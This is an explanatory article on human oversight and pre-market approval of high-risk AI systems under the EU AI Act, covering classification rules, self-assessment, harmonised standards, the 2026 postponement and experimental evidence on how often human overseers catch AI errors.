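# Human oversight and pre-market approval of high-risk AI systems, and the intervention tools built into them

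## Why human oversight and approval before sale are proposed

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that people monitor the system in use and intervene when needed to reduce the risk of harm. Under pre-market approval, a company may not sell a product until an outside authority has examined the evidence and agreed to the sale. Governments have required approval for new medicines for decades, and legal scholars and some AI companies have proposed it for AI. Oversight is the more common demand so far. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that over forty US government policies call for human oversight of, or involvement in, algorithmic decisions.

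The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires the maker of a "high-risk" AI system to show before sale that it meets a list of requirements, including that people can oversee it effectively. A system can be high-risk because of its purpose or because it is part of a product that safety law already covers, such as a car or a medical device. The commentary printed with *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* gives hiring staff and detecting exam fraud as examples of high-risk purposes. These requirements do not apply yet. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), an amending law of July 2026 moved the start date for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028.

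### The terms

Under the Act, the *provider* is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. *Placing on the market* means making the system available in the EU for the first time. The definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page also cover software that a provider gives away, and a company that builds a tool only for its own use is both provider and deployer.

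*Conformity assessment* is the EU procedure for showing, before sale, that a system meets the requirements. Providers often carry it out themselves, so it is weaker than approval. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, reserve the term "approval regulation" for regimes in which a regulator makes the firm test its product and decides from the results whether the firm may proceed. They treat the EU's assessments as a different kind of entry rule.

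Two more terms describe the person's role in oversight. In an invented example, an employer buys a recruitment tool that sorts 1,000 applications a day into people to interview and people to turn down. Of its outputs, 40 are wrong, and two recruiters supervise it. The arrangement is *human-in-the-loop* if an output takes effect only after a recruiter approves it. It is *human-on-the-loop* if the tool sends invitations and rejections by itself while the recruiters watch and can step in. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. When both recruiters are away, applications wait for approval under the first arrangement, while the tool keeps sending rejections under the second.

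(Usage elsewhere is looser. Computer scientists also say "human-in-the-loop" of somebody who labels training data, and Crootof and her co-authors use it for anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision.)

### The case for oversight

Testing, better data and careful documentation reduce a system's errors but do not eliminate them. Human oversight is meant chiefly for the *residual risk*, which is the risk that remains after all other safeguards. In the recruitment case, the provider may have taken every reasonable precaution, and 40 applicants a day still get the wrong answer. Somebody has to catch those errors, or the employer has to accept them. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They also insist that oversight is deliberate work, which an organisation must assign to particular people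 and train them to do.

People can also deal with situations that nobody listed in advance. For example, an applicant may have trained in a country that hardly appears in the tool's data, or have a good explanation for a gap in her career. Crootof and colleagues include adapting a general recommendation to a particular case among the corrective roles a human can play. They list a separate backstop role, in which a human keeps things going when the system breaks down.

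A separate reason for human oversight is that it makes a person responsible for the decision. If someone has made or confirmed it, the applicant can ask that person for reasons, and a court or manager can hold them to account.

Finally, many people think that those affected by a serious decision have a claim to have a human being consider it. European data protection law already recognises a similar claim. Where the law permits a fully automated decision about a person, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives that person at least the right to obtain human involvement, to express a view and to contest the result (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023, *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*). This argument does not depend on the human being more accurate than the machine. A rejected job applicant might want a person to have looked at her file even if the tool makes fewer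 mistakes than recruiters do. Evidence that overseers miss errors therefore damages the argument from residual risk but has little bearing on this one.

The standard objection is that adding a person to a process does not add that person's strengths to it. Crootof and colleagues describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", in which policymakers see a weakness in the algorithm, add a human to fix it, and overlook the new problems that the combination creates. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, similarly criticises current US policy for treating a human reviewer as the default answer. A badly placed overseer may even make matters worse by taking the blame. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) notes that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for technical reasons outside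 the human's control, and warns against making that human a scapegoat.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known explanation of why this happens comes from the psychologist Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers tend to regard human operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can. Operators keep the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection for which few designers have provided any support.

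The tasks left to a human overseer are mostly watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. People are bad at watching. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can watch for them, but then somebody must notice when the alarm has failed. Taking over is also hard, because skill fades without practice and the operator needs more skill than usual when something fails. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest spending on operator training.

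Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for a person to monitor a computer that was installed because it makes decisions better than people do. If the computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, no person can verify in real time that it is deciding correctly. The operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. And if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree.

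Only some of this applies to the two recruiters. Reading applications is more engaging than watching a dial, errors occur in one of every 25 outputs rather than once a year, and a rejection letter, unlike a reactor fault, can wait an hour. But the problem of checking is almost the same. The employer bought the tool because two people could not read 1,000 applications a day properly, and now relies on the same two people to verify 1,000 outputs a day. Over eight hours with no breaks, each of them has just under a minute per application. There is now a good deal of experimental work on how many of the 40 errors they would catch.

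### The case for approval before sale

The obvious alternative to approval is to let companies sell without it and make them pay for any harm. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identified four factors that should determine the choice: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

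Two of these count heavily against relying on lawsuits over AI. Victims often do not know that they are victims. An applicant whom the tool has wrongly rejected sees an ordinary rejection letter, and may never learn that the employer used software. Some firms, too, could not pay for the worst harm they might cause. Lawyers call them "judgment-proof", and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that the problem reaches large firms as well as individuals, with strong evidence for it from environmental liability. (Compulsory insurance is another remedy for that, so an inability to pay does not by itself establish the need for approval.)

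Another reason for approval before sale, according to Malgieri and Pasquale, is that some wrongs arising from AI are too serious to compensate afterwards. They also point out that intervening late can do harm. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT. They think the authority was right, but many users had come to depend on the products and suffered real distress when they vanished. Once many people use a product, leaving it in place and removing it may both do damage, and a regulator can avoid that choice by deciding before release.

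Shavell's question about knowledge is harder for supporters of approval to answer. The maker of an AI system knows far more about it than the buyer does, and usually more than any official. Taken alone, this is a reason to let the maker choose its own precautions and to make it pay for the harm when they fail. Approval addresses this problem by requiring the maker to disclose what it knows. Malgieri and Pasquale propose a licence that would place the burden of proof on the provider, which has the evidence. A high-risk system would be unlawful until its provider had demonstrated that it is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable.

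Better-informed buyers would not be enough. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a US research group's study of what AI regulators might learn from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), stresses that the organisation buying an AI system is often not the one affected by it. When an employer buys a system to screen job applicants, for example, the applicants bear its errors. The employer will notice a bad candidate who got an interview but probably never a good one who did not, so the provider has little commercial reason to fix that kind of mistake.

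Supporters perhaps value pre-market approval most because it requires firms that want to sell a product to produce evidence that would not otherwise exist. The AI Now study cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the regulator probably sets a higher bar for release than the firm would, so the firm tests more. A firm with further products in development also wants a good reputation with the regulator, because most of its future profit depends on later approvals. They add that most of the cost of such a regime comes from the experiments, and that the regulator's decision itself costs little.

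The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* describes approval before sale as "potentially the most powerful stage of regulatory intervention", because the company needs the regulator's approval to sell its product. Once a drug is on the market, the FDA can still monitor it and seek a recall, but its ability to act and its record of success are both significantly weaker. This judgement comes from a group of experts who met to discuss the analogy between drugs and AI, and who did not always agree. It is based on the history of medicines, where a regulator can say exactly what the product is and roughly what might go wrong with it. AI Now thinks the approach translates best to particular applications of AI, and takes no position on whether there should be a new agency.

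Critics such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now quotes, say requiring approval would lead to technological stagnation, and AI Now concedes that the FDA's requirements have reduced competition between drug companies. The other common objection, which is the main argument of *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), is that a check before release cannot reliably predict harms that appear only through use.

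### How oversight and approval fit together

That last objection is also the best reason for having overseers. An examiner has a great deal of power over a system's design before release but can't see what will happen in practice. Overseers can see this, though they can do little about the design. The examiner can establish that a recruiter is able to find out why the hiring tool rejected someone, reverse the rejection and stop the tool. The recruiter can't make up for missing functions by being vigilant, but she can deal with an applicant whom no test anticipated.

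Combining the two safeguards can lead people to rely on one and neglect the other. A provider may pass its assessment on the assumption that overseers will catch the remaining errors, while the overseers check less carefully because the product has passed. The provider's file also cannot show whether a particular employer will give two recruiters enough time for oversight.

Article 14 of the AI Act links human oversight and approval before sale in EU law. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied. It covers both normal use and misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

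The provider does most of the preparation. Before sale it must either build the oversight measures into the system, where this is technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. It must then supply the system in such a way that the overseers can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
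- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority. *Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that, where appropriate, the system should have built-in limits it cannot override, respond to its human operator, and help the overseer decide if, when and how to intervene.

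Nearly everything on the list in Article 14 is something a person must be *able* to do, which an assessor can check before sale by examining the interface. The item on automation bias is an exception, because a provider can put a warning on the screen, but a recruiter who knows that people over-trust software may still over-trust it. The Act also leaves the deployer to work out who the overseer is. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into a list of questions for hiring systems, and one of the first is whether responsibility for oversight lies with the developer, the recruiter or somebody else.

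### What "constant" oversight could mean

Calls for constant human oversight are common, but it is usually unclear whether they mean that a person approves every output or only that someone is always able to step in. Baum and Laux distinguish three kinds of oversight by when it happens. In real-time oversight, a person watches the system run and can stop an output before it takes effect. In delayed oversight, a person reviews the records daily or weekly and corrects the system's future behaviour. In advance oversight, a person sets limits beforehand and revises them based on how the system behaves.

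The difference is large for applicants. If the recruiters review the tool's log every Friday, about 200 wrong answers have already gone out that week, and the review mainly helps later applicants. If the tool holds its letters until the end of the day and the recruiters check them before they go out, Baum and Laux would still call this real-time oversight, since the recruiters can intervene before the output takes effect. Or the employer could decide in advance that the tool may never reject anyone who meets the stated qualifications, and leave those cases to a recruiter.

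EU law requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use (Article 14), but it does not require a person to watch every output. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* interprets this as a duty to make sure that a human can override the system, not a duty to have one present. The one exception, which is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, covers systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. A deployer may not act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law may waive this for police and border work.

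Baum and Laux think that requiring a human to approve each output does not always protect people better. The wording of Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing", and an employer might try to avoid it by having a recruiter click "approve" 500 times a day. This recruiter is in the loop but oversees nothing. A colleague who approves no individual outputs, but has the time, training and authority to intervene, could do more good.

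Often the person who checks individual decisions is the employer's only overseer. In that case, Baum and Laux want someone independent to review the tool's results in bulk. Gaube and colleagues likewise divide oversight between people who correct single outputs, people who study the system's behaviour over time and people who enforce legal and contractual duties. Some errors are visible only across many results. If a hiring tool rejects older applicants slightly more often than it should, a recruiter reading single files is unlikely to notice, but an analyst with three months of results might find the pattern in an afternoon.

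## Deciding whether a system is high-risk and who must check it

Article 14 of the AI Act binds only providers of high-risk systems, so a company must first work out whether its system is high-risk. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it belongs to a product that already needs an outside safety check, or if the Act lists its use and no exemption applies. The provider makes this assessment before sale, and national market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale, can overrule it later.

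The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, take providers through the Act use by use, with examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance company, consultation closed on 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. That version does not seem to have appeared by early December.

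### Intended purpose

Classification depends on the system's *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. How customers actually use the system is a separate matter, and a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it.

This gives the provider some power over the result, which the draft guidelines try to limit. A provider that advertises its office assistant by showing it rank job applicants can't avoid the high-risk classification by forbidding that use in the terms of service. If its materials present the assistant as useful for nearly everything and don't consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended.

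If instead the provider really does exclude hiring, and an employer adapts the assistant to rank applicants anyway, the employer has changed the assistant's intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties under Article 25. The employer may get little help with those duties, because a provider that clearly ruled out high-risk uses does not have to hand over its documentation.

### The route through regulated products

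Annex I of the Act lists EU safety laws for products such as toys, lifts, medical devices and vehicles. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third-party conformity assessment.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency does not qualify. For example, a program that keeps lift doors from closing on a passenger would be a safety component, but one that predicts which floor will be busy normally would not. If a fault in the prediction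 program could make the lift fall, however, that program is also a safety component, however the manufacturer describes it.

Article 14 does not apply directly to every system that is high-risk by this route, because the Act treats the two sections of Annex I differently. The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, although the Commission can exempt products from particular requirements where the product law protects people equally well. Section B covers cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery. The Act applies to these indirectly, through matching requirements that the EU is to write into each sector's own law. The Commission must have the requirements for machinery in force by 2 August 2028.

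### The route through listed uses

Annex III names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. To be covered, a system must have one of the specific uses the Annex lists under an area, not just operate in that area. For employment, these uses include recruiting or selecting people, in particular by targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

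Some of the resulting distinctions are narrow. The Commission considers a system that rates a person's creditworthiness high-risk, but not one that rates a company, even if it also checks an owner who is backing the company's loan. An accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering is complying with its own legal duties, not acting for the police, so its system falls outside the law enforcement area.

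A closed list is easy to apply, but it becomes outdated as new uses appear. The Commission can add uses to the list and must review it every year. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission decided in its May 2026 review that it was too early for changes, but named therapy chatbots and systems that help to develop malware as areas to watch.

### Why adding a human does not change the class

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, so by itself it has no effect on the classification.

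This seems right to me as a reading of the Act's design, and the alternative would be perverse.

If a recruiter's click of approval were enough to take a hiring tool out of the high-risk class, even this minimal oversight would release the provider from its duty to make oversight meaningful.

One of the draft's examples is a tool that runs background checks and labels applicants low, medium or high risk. The employer's procedure includes human review, but in a busy hiring round recruiters may drop the "high risk" applicants without opening their files. The Commission classes the tool as high-risk because its output largely determines who advances.

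The human's role is still evidence about the system's task. For instance, a provider may cite it to argue that the software only prepares material for a person's assessment, which is one of the grounds for exemption.

### The exemption and its paperwork

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it does any one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate files;
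- improves the result of finished human work without materially changing it, such as polishing a text;
- detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them;
- prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing documents.

Systems like these do not normally have a material influence on a decision. The Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly. Scoring or ranking is not a narrow procedural task, and neither is labelling documents "useful" or "less useful", because the labels influence the reader. Software that looks up the relevant law for an official may count as a preparatory task, but software that recommends an outcome does not.

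A system that *profiles* people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate traits such as their reliability or likely performance at work, can never use the exemption. This rules out most software that evaluates job candidates in any way. A provider also cannot split a hiring system into harmless-looking modules and exempt them one by one. The Commission treats the modules as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone, and it applies the same rule to AI agents that work together.

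Nobody has to approve the exemption in advance. Before sale, the provider must write down the system's purpose, why the use is on the list, which condition applies and why the system does no profiling. It must also register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed abolishing this registration in November 2025, but Parliament and the Council refused and only simplified the form, according to the law firm Cooley. Keeping it was wise, because an exempt system carries none of the Act's other high-risk duties, and without the register an authority might never learn that the system existed. An authority that disagrees with the provider can order it to comply, and can fine it for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules.

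### Classifying the recruitment tool

The tool that sorts 1,000 applications a day is neither a product under Annex I nor part of one, so Article 6(1) does not apply. However, Annex III lists filtering job applications as a high-risk use. The tool meets none of the four conditions for exemption, and the fact that it profiles applicants would rule out an exemption anyway. It is therefore high-risk, whether the two recruiters approve every output or only watch.

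The Commission reaches the same answer for a very similar tool, which scores candidates and produces lists such as a "top 5". Recruiters may override it, but its rankings are a primary input to their decisions. Other hiring software fares differently under the draft:

| What the software does | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searches social media and CV databases to draw up a shortlist | High-risk | It filters people |
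| Writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Writes a job description and chooses the qualifications itself | High-risk | Its choices affect who can get the job |
| Checks an applicant's bar membership against the official register | Exempt | It only confirms a fact |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt | Pure logistics |
| Looks for bias in anonymised records of past hiring | Exempt | It examines finished decisions and profiles nobody |
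| Looks for unusual hiring decisions and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics | High-risk | It profiles the recruiters |
| Helps an applicant tailor a CV to a vacancy | Not on the list | The applicant controls it, not the employer |

The draft also exempts software that organises CVs in a database for recruiters to search. This example looks weaker than the others, because the software would be ranking candidates if it sorted search results by suitability.

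### Who carries out the check

Article 43 determines who assesses a high-risk system. For most listed uses, the provider does so itself through a procedure called *internal control*, and no outsider has to see the technical documentation before the first sale. The provider checks its own quality management system, examines the technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that it designed the system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the system.

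The main alternative is a *notified body*, an independent organisation that an EU state has authorised to carry out conformity assessments. It examines the quality management system and the documentation, can demand further tests, and issues a certificate if it is satisfied.

| System | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Listed uses outside biometrics, including hiring, exams, credit, policing and border control | The provider |
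| Biometric systems, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems, where those standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body |
| Products in Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |
| Products in Section B of Annex I | Whoever the sector's own law requires |

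"Biometric systems" here means those that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or infer their emotions. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use one, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

So no use listed in Annex III needs an outside check in every case. Products may not need one either, despite what Article 6(1) suggests. Some product laws let a manufacturer do its own assessment if it follows harmonised standards. Parliament and the Council confirmed in 2026 that a manufacturer keeps this option when it adds high-risk AI to a product, provided that it also applies standards or official specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

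The EU regime therefore mostly does not require approval in Carpenter and Ezell's strict sense, because no regulator decides whether the firm may proceed. A notified body's certificate comes closer, but the provider normally chooses and pays the body. Under the Digital Omnibus, a public authority, the Commission's AI Office, is now responsible for outside assessments of certain systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, although notified bodies will do the work on its behalf. This arrangement largely excludes AI in regulated products, so it will mainly concern biometrics.

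### Should providers assess themselves?

In the Act's preamble, the legislators justified self-assessment by saying that professional certifiers knew product safety but had little experience of the risks in Annex III, so outside checks should stay limited, at least at first. An assessor who does not know how to test a hiring tool for discrimination adds a fee and a delay, and may issue a certificate that people trust too much. Capacity is also a problem. In 2026 Parliament and the Council cited the late arrival of national assessment frameworks as one reason for postponing the rules. They also had to let existing product-safety bodies assess AI while those bodies apply for designation under the Act, which they must do by 28 January 2028.

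Shavell's point about knowledge also supports self-assessment by the provider. Self-assessment is still regulated, because the provider must produce the documentation, sign for it and show it to an authority on request.

A provider that checks its own system also wants to sell it. It chooses the tests and decides when the results are good enough, and if it decides wrongly, the harm falls largely on other people. Supervision after sale corrects this only when somebody notices a problem, and people are far more likely to notice a faulty lift than the wrongful rejection of a job applicant. By this reasoning, hiring is among the uses where an outside check would help most, but the Act leaves the check to the provider.

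For human oversight, self-assessment is probably adequate for some questions and poor for others. A provider can easily check that the stop button works and has little reason to lie about it. It has less incentive to study honestly whether recruiters catch the tool's errors, because the study might show that they don't.

### Harmonised standards

A provider that assesses its own system needs to know what counts as passing, but Article 14's requirement that people can "effectively" oversee the system is too general for an engineer to build from. *Harmonised standards* are meant to supply the detail. European standards organisations write them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it has a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless there is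 evidence to the contrary. Providers may choose not to follow a standard, but they must then show compliance another way.

This gives the people who write the standards unusual influence. If no outsider examines a hiring tool before sale, the standard may be the only detailed account of adequate oversight that the provider consults. For biometrics, whether the provider may do without a notified body also depends on the standard. A complaint to the European Ombudsman touches on who writes the standards. The complainant had asked the Commission about the transparency rules for the standards organisations and about the mix of experts on the committee responsible for AI.

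The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the organisations writing them missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

One of them is prEN 18229-3, the draft European standard on human oversight. DIN, the German standards institute, describes it in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) as a document of terminology, requirements and guidance for any sector, aimed mainly at organisations that bring AI systems to market. DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October. The committee must still deal with the comments and finish the text, and the presumption will begin only when the Commission cites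 the standard.

An international counterpart, ISO/IEC 42105, gives organisations of all kinds guidance on human oversight throughout an AI system's life. The draft, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), went to a twelve-week ballot on 24 November 2025. It may be useful, but following an international standard does not by itself give a system the EU presumption of conformity.

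### The postponement

The Digital Omnibus delayed the rules for listed uses by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products by twelve months, to 2 August 2028. Parliament voted for it on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

Parliament and the Council explain that standards, official guidance and national authorities were all behind schedule, and that keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification. This is a reasonable argument, because a provider that had to comply in August 2026 would have had to guess what "effectively" meant and might have had to rebuild its product when the standard came out.

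But the delay rewards lateness, and nothing guarantees that the remaining standards will be ready by December 2027. Some of the missing help also arrived in the week the deadlines moved, when the guidance that industry had been asking for came out, according to *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a commentary by the Irish law firm William Fry. Meanwhile, job applicants go without the Act's protection for another sixteen months. Data protection and discrimination law already apply to hiring, but neither obliges a provider to build in the means of oversight that Article 14 describes.

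The gap may last much longer for products already on sale. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains that systems that reach the market before 2 December 2027 come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. One sale before the deadline is enough to exempt a whole model until such a change. If the provider of the recruitment tool sells a single copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to private employers for years without meeting Article 14. It would also have a reason to avoid any major redesign, even one that made the tool easier to oversee.

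## How often human overseers catch AI errors

In experiments, people checking an AI system's output have caught between a fifth and two-thirds of its errors. The share depends on who is checking, how hard the cases are and what kind of mistake the system makes. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can usually establish the right answer. Much less comes from hiring, where nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

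An overseer's performance depends on both the share of errors they catch and the share of correct outputs they wrongly reverse. An overseer who reversed outputs by coin toss would catch half of the errors, but would also reverse half of the correct outputs.

### Catching errors without adding new ones

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, describes an overseer by her *sensitivity* and her *criterion*. Sensitivity is how well she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and the criterion is how suspicious she has to be before she intervenes. If she lowers her criterion, she catches more errors but also overturns more correct outputs. To catch more errors while overturning fewer correct outputs, she needs greater sensitivity.

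In the recruitment example, the tool produces 1,000 outputs a day, 40 of them wrong. If the recruiters catch 60% of the wrong ones, they remove 24 errors and leave 16. If they also overturn 5% of the 960 correct outputs, they add 48 errors. The day then ends with 64 errors instead of 40, even though the recruiters caught most of the tool's mistakes.

This happens because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 24 to 1. If the tool is wrong in a share *p* of cases, and the overseers catch a share *h* of the errors and overturn a share *f* of the correct outputs, they reduce the total only when

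*f* × (1 − *p*) < *h* × *p*

If the tool errs in 4% of cases (*p*) and recruiters catch 60% of those errors (*h*), they break even when they wrongly override 2.5% of its correct outputs (*f*), or 24 a day. This limit falls as the tool improves. If the provider cut the errors from 40 a day to 4 and recruiters still caught 60% of them, they could make only two wrongful overrides a day before doing more harm than good.

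The recruiters could respond by intervening less. In the table below, their sensitivity stays fixed and only their criterion changes. The table uses the standard version of the model, in which suspicion follows a bell curve for correct outputs and a bell curve of the same width, but with a higher average, for wrong ones.

| How readily the recruiters override | Wrong outputs caught, of 40 | Correct outputs overturned, of 960 | Errors left |
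|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Only in the clearest cases | 10 | 5 | 35 |
| Reluctantly | 19 | 24 | 45 |
| As in the example | 24 | 48 | 64 |
| Readily | 29 | 96 | 107 |

No criterion gets the total much below 35, and the recruiters reach 35 by letting three-quarters of the tool's errors through. So an overseer with a low catch rate may have found the policy that produces the fewest mistakes, and isn't necessarily lazy.

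The two mistakes are rarely equally bad, although the inequality above weights them equally. A qualified applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects loses the chance of a job, whereas a recruiter who reverses a correct rejection wastes an hour of the employer's time on an interview. If letting an error stand is *k* times as bad as a wrongful override, the right-hand side of the inequality is multiplied by *k*. Recruiters who catch 60% of errors and wrongly overturn 5% of correct outputs do more good than harm once *k* exceeds 2. If *k* is 10, they can overturn up to a quarter of correct outputs before oversight does more harm than good. A wrongful override can also be the worse mistake, for instance when a driver cancels a necessary emergency stop. Because applicants bear the harm of missed errors, the employer will tend to prefer an overseer who is more reluctant to override the tool than applicants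 would want.

A single accuracy figure does not distinguish between missing errors and rejecting correct work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models as overseers of compliance work. Showing them an elaborate record of how someone had done the work did not make them miss more errors, but it made some of them confidently reject correct work. The researchers could detect this change in the criterion for rejecting work only because they counted the two kinds of mistake separately.

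### Reading medical images

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias in AI-assisted medicine. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying breast images, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers supplied the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

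| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch had expected wrong suggestions to sway the less experienced readers but was surprised that they also swayed the experts. Even when the suggestion was right (middle column), the radiologists gave a different rating about a fifth of the time. With both columns combined, the inexperienced group did worse than the suggestions alone, and the very experienced group did about as well.

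These figures probably don't carry over directly to a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the radiologists were responding to purported AI advice, not a real product. A real product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would not stay in use for long, and radiologists might trust a better one more. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every case they rated, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have got right without one.

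A more recent experiment compared readers' performance with and without a commercial AI product. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed the cases alone, then again with the AI six weeks later. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a July 2026 report on the results by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a set of 60 cases that included 14 cancers the AI had missed. The readers found a median of 71% of those cancers alone and 39% with the AI. When using the AI, they also fixated on the images slightly less often and for slightly less time.

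On healthy cases where the AI raised a false alarm, the same readers improved, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%. The AI therefore misled them much more when it flagged nothing than when it raised a false alarm. That is worrying for oversight because an overseer can examine an alarm but has no particular place to look when the AI flags nothing. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only ten readers and two-thirds of the cases were cancers.

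An AI's false alarms can mislead novices. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked scans for bulges in brain arteries. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both with and without the AI.

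Overseers did far better in an experiment on knee scans. Researchers in Beijing asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to diagnose tears of a knee ligament on 200 MRI scans, once with an AI system and once without, in random order and at least two weeks apart. The clinicians saw the AI's diagnosis with a measure of its confidence. Beforehand, the researchers showed them examples of the AI's mistakes and warned them not to rely on it completely.

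The clinicians were right 87.2% of the time alone and 96.4% of the time with the AI. Across all 8,000 assisted readings, the AI was wrong about 9% of the time, and the clinicians ended with the right answer in two-thirds of those cases. When the AI was right, they ended with a wrong answer less than 1% of the time. The clinicians and the AI together were therefore more accurate than either alone. If the two recruiters did as well, they would cut the tool's errors from 40 a day to about 20.

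The clinicians still showed automation bias. In 132 readings, a clinician who had been right alone made a mistake by following the AI, and these readings made up 45.5% of all the mistakes in the assisted round. But in 833 readings, the AI helped a clinician correct a mistake. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them at all.

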